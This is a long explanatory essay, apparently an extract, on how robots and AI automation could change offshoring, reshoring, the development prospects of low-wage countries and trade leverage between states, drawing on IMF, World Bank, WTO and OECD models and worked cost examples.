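# How AI-driven automation could change where goods are made and which states hold leverage

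## How wages, machines and trade costs decide where goods are made

Over the past half century, manufacturers in rich countries have moved much of their production to countries with lower wages and shipped the goods back, a practice economists call offshoring. It gave the receiving countries jobs and export income, and left the rich countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Robots and AI systems could weaken both effects, because a factory that employs few people saves little by moving to where wages are low. Economists and scholars of international security disagree about how far this will go and which states would gain power from it.

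Offshoring has no commonly accepted definition (Klimek 2020, *Offshoring of white-collar services*), which makes it hard to measure. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses the related term "international sourcing" when a firm moves work it did or bought at home to an enterprise abroad, whether or not the firm owns that enterprise. A carmaker that moves its wiring work to Mexico would count whether the work goes to its own plant or to a Mexican company. Reshoring is the return of production to the home country, but some studies also count production that never left because machines made staying cheaper. Two totals for reshoring can therefore differ because they use different definitions, even when the facts are not in dispute.

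The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) represents the robot industry. Its *Industrial robots* describes robots as a way for companies in high-cost countries to bring back work they had sent to cheaper labour. The IFR's outlook for 2026, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, suggests instead that trade policy and the wish for more resilient supply chains move factories first, and that the new plants in high-wage countries then need robots. A rise in robot sales alongside reshoring is therefore weak evidence that robots caused the reshoring.

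### Comparative advantage and trade in parts

The standard explanation of which country exports what is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817, and not low wages alone. A country has a comparative advantage in a good if, to make it, the country gives up less of the other goods its workers could have made than its trading partners would. LibreTexts' *Glossary* defines an absolute advantage as being able to produce a good at a lower labour cost. A country can be worse at making everything, and so have no absolute advantage, but still have a comparative advantage in something.

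Suppose workers at home need 10 hours to make a pump and 2 hours to make a shirt, while workers abroad need 40 hours and 4 hours. Home workers are faster at both, but they could make five shirts in the time they take to make a pump, while foreign workers could make ten. Both countries gain if home sells pumps for between five and ten shirts each. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. For each country to undercut the other in one good, the foreign wage must be between a quarter and a half of the home wage. In this example, wages are lower abroad because workers there are less productive.

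Suppose robots at home cut the time needed to make a shirt to half an hour, ignoring the cost of the robots. Home now gives up twenty shirts to make a pump, while the foreign country gives up ten, so trade reverses and home exports shirts and imports pumps. If the robots instead cut the time for both goods to a quarter, home still gives up five shirts to make a pump, and the direction of trade doesn't change. In both cases the foreign wage falls relative to the home wage. Automation can therefore leave a poor country with something to export while its workers' wages fall further behind those in richer countries.

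Countries often specialise in stages of production rather than whole products. A washing machine made in one country may contain a motor from another and steel from a third. Such parts and materials are called intermediate inputs. In their Macmillan textbook on international economics, Robert Feenstra and Alan Taylor model offshoring as trade in production activities. If low-skilled labour is cheap abroad, a firm gains by offshoring the activities that use a lot of it and keeping the rest at home. They describe US offshoring to Mexico as mostly low-skilled work and to India as mostly high-skilled services. They expect offshoring to bring overall gains, though smaller ones where it worsens the home country's terms of trade.

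### Landed cost: a worked example

A firm that chooses between two sites compares landed costs, meaning the full cost of a good delivered to the buyer's country:

Landed cost = labour + machines + energy + inputs + freight and tariffs

In this invented example, one unit of a product takes 2 hours of labour, which costs $35 an hour at home or $5 abroad. Inputs cost $60 per unit in either place, and freight and tariffs add $12 to each imported unit. Robots can cut the labour to 0.2 hours per unit. For simplicity, the machine cost includes energy.

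| Plant | Labour | Machines | Inputs | Freight and tariff | Landed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, by hand | $70 | $0 | $60 | $0 | $130 |
| Abroad, by hand | $10 | $0 | $60 | $12 | $82 |
| Home, robots at $15 a unit | $7 | $15 | $60 | $0 | $82 |
| Abroad, robots at $15 a unit | $1 | $15 | $60 | $12 | $88 |
| Home, robots at $10 a unit | $7 | $10 | $60 | $0 | $77 |
| Abroad, robots at $10 a unit | $1 | $10 | $60 | $12 | $83 |
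| Home, robots at $10 a unit, inputs 20% dearer | $7 | $10 | $72 | $0 | $89 |

Made by hand, a unit costs $82 from the foreign plant and $130 from the home plant. Robots that cost $15 a unit lower the home plant's cost to $82 as well. The foreign plant gains nothing by installing them, because they would save it only $9 a unit in wages. If the robots cost $10 a unit, the home plant becomes cheaper, at $77. But if inputs are also 20% more expensive at home, its cost rises to $89 and the foreign plant is cheaper again.

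Automation has shrunk the difference in labour cost between the two sites from $60 a unit to $6. That is less than the freight and tariff, and less than a modest difference in the price of parts. Parts prices may well differ, because a factory relies on a supplier network, which is the nearby makers of parts, tools and services. If those suppliers moved abroad along with the factories, a plant that returns home has to import its parts and pay freight and tariffs on them.

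High-wage countries have more reason to automate early. In the same example, the robots save 1.8 hours of labor a unit, worth $63 at home and $9 abroad. A home plant should therefore automate as soon as the machines cost less than $63 a unit, though it cannot match the cost of the import until they fall to $15. Below $9 the foreign plant automates too, and because machines then cost both plants the same, cheaper robots no longer change the gap between them. Home production is then $6 a unit cheaper, which is the $12 of freight and tariff minus the remaining $6 difference in wages. If inputs cost only 10% more at home, that advantage would disappear.

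The formula treats machine cost per unit and wages as fixed, but both can change. Machine cost per unit depends on volume as well as on the price of a robot: equipment that costs $1.5 million over its life adds $15 to each of 100,000 units, but $10 to each of 150,000. Wages or exchange rates abroad can fall when orders leave. With robots at $10 a unit, the foreign wage would have to halve, to $2.50 an hour, for the handmade import to match the $77 cost of making the product at home. Once both plants run on robots, such a fall would help the foreign plant little, since even a wage of zero would save it only $1 a unit.

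### Industrial robots, humanoid robots and software agents

The machines differ in what they can do and in which part of the landed cost they change. The international standard that IFR uses for its statistics defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes, working in an industrial setting. In practice it is usually an arm that welds, lifts or assembles. IEEE's *Industrial robots* distinguishes robots from fixed automation by their ability to be reprogrammed. New software lets a robot work on a different part, while a single-purpose transfer machine can do only the job it was built for. A firm can therefore spread the price of one robot over several products, including some that it makes in small numbers.

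Robot totals depend on what statisticians count as a robot. Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) explain in *World Robotics 2025* that a remote-controlled arm is not a robot under the standard, because it lacks autonomy. A wheeled platform that carries goods around a factory counts as a service robot. If it also has an arm, IFR counts the arm separately as an industrial robot. Countries are usually compared by robot density, which IFR defines as the number of robots per 10,000 employees. For factories, that means industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. Density rises when a country installs robots, but also when it loses factory jobs and keeps the robots it has.

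Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape and are meant for workplaces built for people. IFR describes the aim as one general-purpose machine that can do many tasks and learn some of them from demonstration. If it worked, a factory could automate a job without rebuilding the workplace around a fixed arm, but that is still mostly a hope. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports IFR's first count, which found that about 7,000 humanoids were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots that year. The count includes only machines that look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people, though they need not have legs. Many of the 7,000 went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI models, and carmakers were testing a handful or a few dozen in their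 plants.

Inria (2026), the French computer science institute, finds two features common to definitions of AI software agents: a degree of autonomy in reaching a goal, and a connection with their environment, often in collaboration with other agents. In a manufacturing firm, an agent might order parts, plan shipments or write the program that a robot runs. This reduces the hours spent on office work, but agents have no body, so people or robots still do the lifting and fitting. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found AI models still limited in tasks that involve the physical world, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. AI also affects the factory floor indirectly, through robots. IFR expects advances in AI and machine vision to widen the range of jobs robots can do, while easier programming makes them cheaper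 to put to work, which lowers the machine cost in the formula.

### Leverage: unequal dependence and chokepoints

Where goods are made also affects how much leverage states have over one another. Leverage is the ability to make another state change course by threatening to withhold something it cannot easily replace. The classic account is the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which uses Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours as a leading case. Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade adds to a state's power. Through the "supply effect", as Barry Eichengreen describes it in a 2026 column on interest.co.nz, a state uses trade to stockpile resources and shift its dealings toward reliable partners, which makes it harder to pressure. The other, the influence effect, comes from the partner's fear of losing the trade.

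Trade gives one state influence over another only if the other depends on it more. Suppose a small state exports $10 billion of goods a year, $4 billion of it to a large state that imports $400 billion in total. Those sales are 40% of the small state's exports but only 1% of the large state's imports, so ending the trade would hurt both states, but the small one much more. The large state's threat to stop buying is weaker if the small state can quickly find other buyers.

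In the worked example, a buyer who loses the $82 import pays $48 more per unit when home production costs $130. With robots at $15, a home plant can make the unit for $82, so once the plant exists, a foreign state can no longer raise the buyer's costs by cutting off the import. But if that state also supplies the robots or the $60 of inputs, it can still stop the home factory. Automation would then have moved the dependence to an earlier stage of production without ending it.

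Hirschman wrote when international financial markets were inactive, as Eichengreen notes, and looked mainly at trade between pairs of countries. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at whole networks instead. They observe that networks of finance and information tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send payment instructions, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Although nobody designed SWIFT as a weapon, a state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence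 as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms that run the hub. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT users and cut them off when they agreed to do so, but that on the internet the United States could collect information but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut out. The size of the United States does not explain the difference, since it is the same country in both cases.

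The theory in the 2019 article mostly excludes commodities that have many suppliers and don't need shared network infrastructure. If forty countries can sew a shirt, for example, none of them has a chokepoint. In discussions of supply chains, "chokepoint" has a wider meaning than in the article. It refers to a stage that one state or a few firms control and that others cannot quickly bypass.

### Five views of what automation changes

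Some argue that automation ends the advantage of low wages, and Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that it could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. Others expect automation to expand trade with low-wage countries, because firms that produce more cheaply sell more and so buy more inputs from abroad. Others predict that automated production will concentrate in China, where factories installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, by IFR's count. Some expect energy, materials and compute (the processing capacity, mainly AI chips in data centres, used to train and run AI systems) to replace wages as the source of leverage. Some also see a security danger, because a government that no longer depends on its people for economic output may be freer to ignore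 them at home and to fight abroad.

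## The case that automation ends the advantage of low wages

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu said in Axios' *Robots could hobble developing countries* (2017) that every fast-growing country of the previous seven decades had relied on factory exports made with cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz likewise call export-led manufacturing the one development model that has proved enormously successful over the past fifty years. If machines can do the same work for less, countries that have not yet industrialised lose the first step the others took.

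### How factory exports raised incomes

South Korea is the usual example. It rejected advice to specialise in rice, in which it then had a comparative advantage, and built up industry instead. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary, traces the path from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. Income per head rose nearly 500-fold, from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. US prices rose almost tenfold over the same period, so the real increase was closer to fifty-fold.

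The commentary compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. A gap that wide easily covers freight and some loss of quality. Sewing and food processing also needed little capital, so a country could start with few machines and pay for the next stage out of the profits. Workers learned precision assembly, supervisors learned quality control, and some of them left to start firms or train others. Low wages alone were not enough, and the commentary also credits South Korea's institutions and American support.

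A country that loses its sewing orders to machines loses wages, as well as the profits and trained workers it would have used to move into electronics. An automated factory on the same site would still earn export revenue, but it would train few people because it would employ few. Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a worse case, in which a densely populated country exports manufactured goods and imports much of its food. If cheaper machine-made goods push its wages below the cost of living, part of its population goes hungry.

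The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik argued in *New Technologies, Global Value Chains, and Developing Economies* (2018) that low wages were already becoming less of an advantage. He sees two problems that make each other worse. New technology favours skills, which poor countries lack, and so erodes their advantage in labour-intensive work. Global value chains, in which the stages of production are spread over several countries, also make it harder to use cheap labour in place of machines, because foreign buyers want parts of exact and uniform quality. A supplier cannot make up for worse equipment by hiring more people, so it has to buy much the same machines as a supplier in a rich country or stay out of the chain.

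Rodrik's argument holds even if no factory moves back to a rich country. He, Xinshen Diao, Mia Ellis and Margaret McMillan later studied manufacturers in Tanzania and Ethiopia and found that the larger ones used far more capital per worker than one would expect in such poor countries. Those firms were productive but added few jobs, while small firms hired people without becoming more productive. A country can apparently keep its place in world trade and still lose most of the jobs that used to come with it.

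### Korinek and Stiglitz: richer world, poorer exporter

Progress is labour-saving, in the sense Korinek and Stiglitz use, if it reduces the demand for labour at existing wages. Their model has a poor country that owns nothing but labour. Its workers make simple parts, which rich countries buy and combine with capital to make consumer goods. World output is

Y = K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is all the labour in the world and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Labour is all that the poor country sells, so the wage is also its terms of trade.

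Automation raises α, capital's share of output, because capital takes over tasks that workers used to do. World output grows, but workers get a smaller share of it. Suppose there are 3 units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.35 to 0.45. World output rises by 11.6%, and the wage falls by 5.6%. With 10 units of capital per worker, the same change would raise the wage by 6.5%, because labour is scarcer relative to capital and saving it adds more to output. The units are arbitrary, so the example shows only that wages can rise or fall. The poor country loses when capital is plentiful enough for firms to adopt the new technology but not plentiful enough for the growth in output to make up for labour's smaller share.

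If the winners and losers lived in one country, its government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. Here they live in different countries, and no existing institution could make transfers between them on that scale.

The loss may be temporary, because higher returns lead people to build more capital, which raises wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if labour is the only input the world cannot make more of, and the interest rate returns to its old level, workers end up better off than before. But if land, minerals or skilled labour are also scarce, their owners may gain more than the economy as a whole does, and unskilled workers can lose permanently. Whether poor countries face a few bad decades or a lasting decline therefore depends largely on which other inputs are scarce.

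The same algebra applies to progress that saves natural resources. An oil exporter that buys its food with oil revenue would be in serious trouble if AI cut the world's demand for oil. Korinek and Stiglitz expect exporters of rare earth metals to fare much better.

Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI to concentrate profits. An AI program costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, and a firm with many users collects data that improves its product further. A few firms could therefore serve the whole world, and the countries that host them would become what they call "superstar countries". Poor countries used to catch up partly by using publicly funded research that was open to anyone, but private companies hold much of the knowledge about AI. They think China, unlike many developing countries, may be among the winners because its economy has changed so much.

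### A two-country model of the robot revolution

How large could the effect be? Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an IMF working paper, simulate a rich country and a poor one that trade and lend to each other. Workers cannot move between them. Both countries make the same good from ordinary capital (K), labour (L) and "robots" (Z), a word that here covers AI and every other new technology that can do a worker's job:

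Y = A · K^0.35 · V^0.65

V = [e^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) · (bZ)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

V is the combined work of people and robots, b is the productivity of robots, and e sets the weight of human labour. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with robots. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of a robot, firms use about σ% more robots per worker.

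The countries differ only in A, their total factor productivity, which is how much they produce from given inputs. A is 1 in the rich country and about 0.19 in the poor one. This makes output per head 15 times as high in the rich country, matching the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Income from robots starts at 4% of the rich country's total income. The "robot revolution" is a doubling of b in both countries.

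The first effect comes from the share of robots in production. Wages in the rich country are about 14 times those in the poor country, and the ratio of robots per worker equals the wage ratio raised to the power σ. With σ at 3, the rich country begins with more than 2,700 times as many robots per worker, so better robots have a large effect on its economy but little effect on the poor country's. The table shows the long-run gain in GDP per head. The 39% figure comes from the paper, and the other values follow from its equations and parameters.

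| σ | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.15% |

The more easily robots replace workers, the less the poor country gains. In this version, it loses no output in the long run, but it falls much further behind the rich country.

The result depends on a rough estimate of σ. Alonso and colleagues found that, across 43 countries in 2010, 1% higher wages went with about 1.65% higher robot density. Changes over time gave a figure closer to 3. They treat 1.5 to 3 as a plausible range and leave rigorous estimation to others. The data also cover only industrial robots, while the model is about AI in general.

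Better robots also raise the return on capital, above all in the rich country, so savers in the poor country lend their money abroad. The poor country's stock of ordinary capital shrinks, and with σ at 3 its GDP falls in absolute terms for a time. In the model, if robot productivity doubled overnight, before anyone had saved more, the world interest rate would jump from 4.2% to about 5.9% and the poor country's GDP would drop by about 9%, which is the upper limit on the loss. In the simulation the doubling takes four years, during which the rich country builds up capital, so the fall is somewhat smaller. The loss then takes more than a decade to halve, because the interest rate comes down only as fast as the rich country completes its investment.

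Welfare need not fall with GDP, however, because the poor country's savers now own claims on productive robots abroad, and in the long run the country consumes more than it produces. If its government blocked the outflow of capital, it would avoid most of the fall in GDP but give up nearly all of that later gain. The model treats each country as a single household that both works and owns the assets, but in a real country the people whose wages fall for years may own no foreign assets.

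The size of this effect is also in doubt. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2021) built a model with 17 regions in which firms adopt new technology when it is profitable, and found that automation had only a small effect on world interest rates. Without a marked rise in those rates, little capital would leave poorer economies. GDP per head still became much more unequal between regions in their model. By contrast, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* that more expensive capital holds back growth in Asia's poorer economies at first, while the richer ones adopt AI early and gain at once. They describe the divergence as temporary but possibly long-lasting.

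The poor country's GDP falls permanently only in an extended version of the model with two goods and two kinds of worker, and the fall comes from the terms of trade. Skilled workers are 30% of the workforce in the rich country and 2% in the poor one, and the poor country makes only the good that needs more unskilled labour. Robots replace unskilled workers and complement skilled ones. When robots improve, unskilled wages fall, and so does the price of the good that the poor country sells, which makes investment there less attractive. If σ is high, the poor country's output of that good shrinks permanently while the rich country's grows, which Alonso and colleagues liken to reshoring.

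This last result depends on the assumption that robots replace only unskilled workers. The gap widens and capital flows out of the poor country even when robots can replace any worker. Restricting robots to unskilled work makes the gap smaller, with the rich country's gain falling from 39% to 23%. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the relative price of the poor country's good would rise. AI that does the work of accountants and programmers could therefore improve the terms of trade of a country that exports shirts, at least until machines can sew as cheaply as its workers.

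The journal version, *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022), reaches the same main conclusion. In its model, neither good has any special value for growth, and no one learns by making things. The lost training and profits that matter so much in the South Korean story would therefore add to the simulated losses.

### Why buying the same robots may not help

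In the model of Alonso and colleagues, the poor country buys few robots because its workers are cheap and each robot saves little. This happens even though robots improve equally in the rich and poor countries and can earn the same return in either. The model therefore already allows for the objection that a factory in Dhaka could buy the same robot arm as one in Ohio and still pay less for the remaining work. In the landed-cost example, the low-wage plant also had less reason to automate, and even with the same robots it lost the order unless cheaper inputs made up for freight and tariffs.

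Cheap labour also delays automation in the economy as a whole. In a technical note, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving models firms that automate a task once a machine costs no more than the labour it replaces. If machine costs fall by 20% a year, a country with wages a tenth as high as another's reaches that point about ten years later, and later still if machines cost more to install and run there. Such a delay can open a wide gap when the leading economies are growing fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Britain's GDP per head was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

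New technology reaches poor countries sooner than it used to. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri Ferrer, who found that steamships took 131 years to reach Indonesia after their first use in England, while the personal computer reached Vietnam in 11. But once a technology arrives, it spreads less widely in poor countries than in rich ones, and that gap has grown. This gap may account for as much as 80% of the divergence in incomes since 1820. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) take a similar view of AI, arguing that whether poorer countries catch up depends less on access than on their capacity to turn cheaper intelligence into productivity. IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now* (2026) cites an IMF estimate that AI will add just 0.2% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over the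 next decade at current levels of preparedness.

These replies explain why the gap between countries would widen better than they explain why poor countries would lose the export sales they already have. A slow adopter whose handmade exports are still cheaper than the machine-made product loses no orders by waiting. Its sales could even grow, as in the rival trade model that Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers present in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*. Some developing countries have also adopted robots quickly. Alonso and colleagues calculate that middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, largely because of China. Acemoglu named China in 2017 as a likely loser from robots, along with Vietnam and Indonesia, but eight years later Chinese factories installed more new robots than factories in all other countries combined.

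### If AI becomes far more capable

The AI Frontiers commentary considers AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Many developing countries, especially in Africa, had hoped to export digital services without first industrializing, but AI may automate that work even sooner than factory work. Manufacturing would then be their remaining way to grow richer, and the commentary expects it to need more capital. Garment factories are beginning to need AI-controlled cutting systems to compete internationally. In the past, sewing moved to a poorer country every few decades as wages rose. If entry becomes expensive, the current producers may automate and keep the industry instead of losing it to poorer countries.

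Even current producers may shed most of their workers. The commentary cites predictions that Bangladesh could lose as much as 60% of its garment jobs within 15 years, though it acknowledges that there is no concrete evidence yet of AI's effect on manufacturing. Losing those jobs would not necessarily move production elsewhere. Bangladesh could export as many shirts as before with far fewer workers, which would protect its export revenue but not its workers' jobs or training.

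Korinek and Stiglitz describe the extreme case, in which machines do everything workers do for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. Because of comparative advantage, a poor country could still export something if wages fell low enough, but nobody could live on those wages. They do not consider large-scale replacement of labour unlikely, and argue that even a 10% chance would justify preparing for it.

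Governments would differ greatly in their ability to respond. A country that designs AI models, makes chips or runs data centres can tax the gains and support the workers who lose their jobs. A country whose main asset was cheap labour would have less to tax and less leverage, since its customers could make the goods at home. According to AI Frontiers, 15 African countries had published AI strategies by 2025, and an alliance of African states had set up a $60 billion fund to build their own AI capabilities.

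## The case that automation expands trade with low-wage countries

A factory in a low-wage country may compete with one in a rich country, but it may also be its supplier. A German carmaker that installs robots might start making a part it used to import. But if its cars also become cheaper and it sells more of them, it needs more wiring, castings and seat covers, some of which come from abroad. Its total imports rise if these extra foreign orders are worth more than the imports it replaced.

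In the landed-cost example, the foreign plant earned $70 a unit before freight, which covered $60 of inputs and $10 of labour. Suppose robots bring the assembly home, but the home plant buys its $60 of inputs from the same foreign country. Ignoring freight on the parts, that country's exports grow in value if the home plant sells at least 17% more units than the foreign plant did. That is a large increase to expect from a price cut of only $5, from $82 to $77. Automation is more likely to raise the foreign country's exports when the plant was at home all along, because that country then has no assembly work to lose and sells more inputs with every extra unit.

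### A model with robots, parts and the cheapest supplier

In a 2018 World Bank working paper, Bastos and colleagues put both effects into one model. It has a high-wage North and a low-wage South, and every industry makes parts and then final goods. Both stages use parts, an industry-specific fixed factor, and work made up of many tasks. Robots or people can do a fraction K of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. In some industries K is zero. Buyers get each part and each final good from whichever country can deliver it most cheaply, including trade costs.

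Robots rent for the same price everywhere. The share of tasks that they take is

share = K · R^(−ν) / (R^(−ν) + W^(−ν))

where R is the cost of using a robot for a typical task, W is the cost of using a worker, and ν measures how strongly firms react to a difference between the two. Some tasks suit robots better than others, so firms do not switch all at once. If robots and workers cost the same, robots take half of the tasks they are able to do. With K at 0.5 and ν at 9, the values in the paper's simulation, that is 25% of all tasks. If robots are 10% cheaper than workers, they take 36%.

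Bastos and colleagues set wages in line with each region's GDP per head, in thousands of dollars, and lower the cost of a robot from 59 to 5 on the same scale. The shares in the table follow from the formula if wages stay at their starting level.

| Cost of a robot | North (wage 39.5) | Other developed countries (wage 26.7) | South (wage 5.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 29.5 | 46.6% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
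| 10 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 38.2% |

As in the landed-cost example, high-wage firms automate first. Their costs fall, and they export more to the South. Their imports from the South could rise or fall, because they start making some goods they used to import, but they also produce more and need more parts. Theory does not settle which effect is larger, so Bastos and colleagues looked at trade data.

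### What happened to trade where firms installed robots

The data cover trade in 16 industries from 1995 to 2015 between two dozen developed countries and 181 countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. All of the developed countries are European except the United States. The method compares industries within the same pair of countries in the same year. For example, it tests whether Germany's imports from Vietnam in 2010 were higher in the industries where Germany used more robots, after allowing for worldwide trends in each industry. If Germany bought more from Vietnam in every industry that year, perhaps because the exchange rate moved, the method does not attribute that increase to robots.

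Such a comparison would still mislead if trade caused firms to install robots, for example to survive competition from cheap imports. Bastos and colleagues therefore use an instrumental variable to predict how many robots an industry uses without using data on its trade. They multiply the share of the industry's jobs that robots could do (based on US occupations in 1980) by the country's initial income per head (a proxy for wages) and the number of robots in the world (a proxy for how cheap robots have become). The product is largest in rich countries, in industries with a lot of welding and assembly, and late in the period.

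The instrument predicts actual robot use well. It is valid only if this combination affects trade only through robots. That would be false if other new technology spread through the same industries and countries at the same time. Bastos and colleagues checked this by controlling for computers, other capital, materials and tariffs, and the estimates barely changed.

The table shows the change in trade associated with a 10% increase in robot density, measured in robots per million hours worked.

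| Estimate | Imports from the South | Exports to the South | Net imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.6% |
| With the instrument | +6.1% | +11.8% | −5.7% |
| Same, without the three industries with most robots | +8.6% | +16.3% | −7.7% |
| Same, low- and middle-income partners only | +5.7% | +11.9% | −6.2% |
| Same, high-income partners only | +10.5% | +11.1% | no clear change |

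The main result, in the second row, is that 10% higher robot density is associated with 6.1% more imports from poorer countries, 11.8% more exports to them and 5.7% lower net imports. These figures come from the 2018 version, and Bastos and colleagues repeat them in a March 2020 version. The abstract of their 2023 article in the *Journal of International Economics* reports effects in the same directions but gives no numbers.

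"Net imports" here means imports relative to exports, not the trade deficit in dollars. Suppose a rich country imports $300 million of an industry's goods from the South and exports $100 million. After the increase in robots, it would import $318.3 million and export $111.8 million. Its "net imports" would fall, but its deficit would grow by $6.5 million. The percentages are smaller where robots are scarce because the regressions use the logarithm of one plus robot density. In an industry with one robot per million hours, 10% more robots goes with only about 3% more imports.

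Because the method compares industries, it cannot show whether a country's total imports from the South rose. If robots raised exports so much that the currency strengthened, the comparison would not capture the effect on all the other industries. The sample is also mostly European, and research on the United States alone has found a different result.

Bastos and colleagues conclude that imports rise mainly because of demand for parts, since imports of parts rise more than imports of other goods. Under a UN classification, imports of intermediate inputs rise by 6.8% and imports of other goods by 5.6%. If only products with "parts" or "components" in their description count as inputs, the figures are 8.6% and 4.9%. But both differences are well within the margins of error, and demand for parts doesn't explain why imports of other goods rise by around 5%.

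### Simulated wages and welfare

To estimate the effect on whole economies, Bastos and colleagues fit the model to trade in 2005 and then lower the price of robots by up to about 90%. Real wages in the North fall at first but end up higher than before.

The turn happens because of K. When the cost of a robot halves from 59 to 29.5, northern firms need about 47% fewer workers for the same amount of work, but at unchanged wages the work becomes only 13% cheaper, so sales do not grow enough to make up for the lost jobs. When the cost falls further, to 10, the work is 37% cheaper than at the start, but the reduction in workers has grown only to 49%, because robots already do nearly all the tasks they can. From then on, cheaper robots mostly lower prices and raise sales, which increases demand for the tasks that only people can do.

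Welfare in the North, meaning what its people can afford to consume, rises throughout because cheaper goods and income from robots outweigh the lost wages. In the South, exports of final goods fall in the industries that use robots, while exports of parts rise. Real wages and welfare there also tend to rise, partly because consumer goods get cheaper. Even with robots 90% cheaper, real wages in every region stay between 2% below and 4% above their starting level. The South gains more if trade costs are low, because northern robots affect it mainly through trade.

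Two choices in the simulation favour the South. Its "South" consists of Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Turkey and Taiwan, which all had large manufacturing sectors by 2005. A poorer country that makes few parts would get cheaper imports but little of the extra demand. The simulation also excludes robots from food, textiles and farming, so the South keeps the industries in which poor countries usually start. The South would lose that protection if machines could sew, as the pessimists fear.

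### Two models of AI and trade

*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), a World Trade Organization (WTO) staff paper, simulates how AI might affect trade and growth over 15 years. It starts from an estimate of how much AI will raise productivity in the United States, then adjusts it for each industry and country according to which occupations AI can help with and how good the digital infrastructure is. In the model, AI also lowers trade costs. For example, translation costs fall by 25.5% and trade costs related to logistics by 19.5%, both based on a survey of businesses.

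The paper has four scenarios, which differ in how far less-prepared economies catch up. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* and a later presentation, the WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026), give these results for three of them, as gains by 2040 compared with a world without the new AI:

| Assumption about poorer economies | World GDP | World trade | Low-income GDP | Middle-income GDP |
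|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not catch up | +12.0% | +33.7% | +8% | +11% |
| They close half the gap in digital infrastructure | +12.2% | +35.5% | +11% | +12% |
| They also become as productive with AI as the best region | +13.2% | +36.7% | +15% | +14% |

If the other economies do not catch up, high-income economies gain 14% and AI widens the gap between countries, although every group gains. The gain for low-income economies nearly doubles between the top and bottom rows because of the modellers' assumptions about catch-up. The model does not explain how a low-income country would come to use AI as productively as the best region in the world. The two catch-up scenarios also assume that AI raises productivity most for medium-skilled workers, while the first scenario assumes this for high-skilled workers, so catch-up is not the only difference between the rows.

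The trade figure depends heavily on what the model includes. In 2024, WTO economists projected that AI would raise trade by only 14% by 2040. According to the WTO, the new figure is higher because the model now includes faster productivity growth, rapidly growing trade in AI services and more ways for AI to cut trade costs. Trade in services that firms can deliver online grows most, by 42%. A few regions produce most AI services, so part of this growth consists of other countries buying AI from them. These purchases add to world trade without creating exports for low-wage countries.

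In the scenario without catch-up, the WTO projects income gains of 17.6% for owners of capital, compared with 7.2% for low-skilled workers and 3.4% for high-skilled workers. A country that owns little capital would receive little of the gain to capital. The WTO also warns that AI could make economies that rely on cheap, low-skilled labour less competitive and add to the pressure for reshoring, so it does not reject the pessimistic view.

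*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), an OECD paper published in March, examines in more detail how gains pass from one country to another. It estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head over the next decade, depending on the country. The WTO's gains of 8% to 15% over 15 years are in the same range, at about 0.5% to 0.9% a year.

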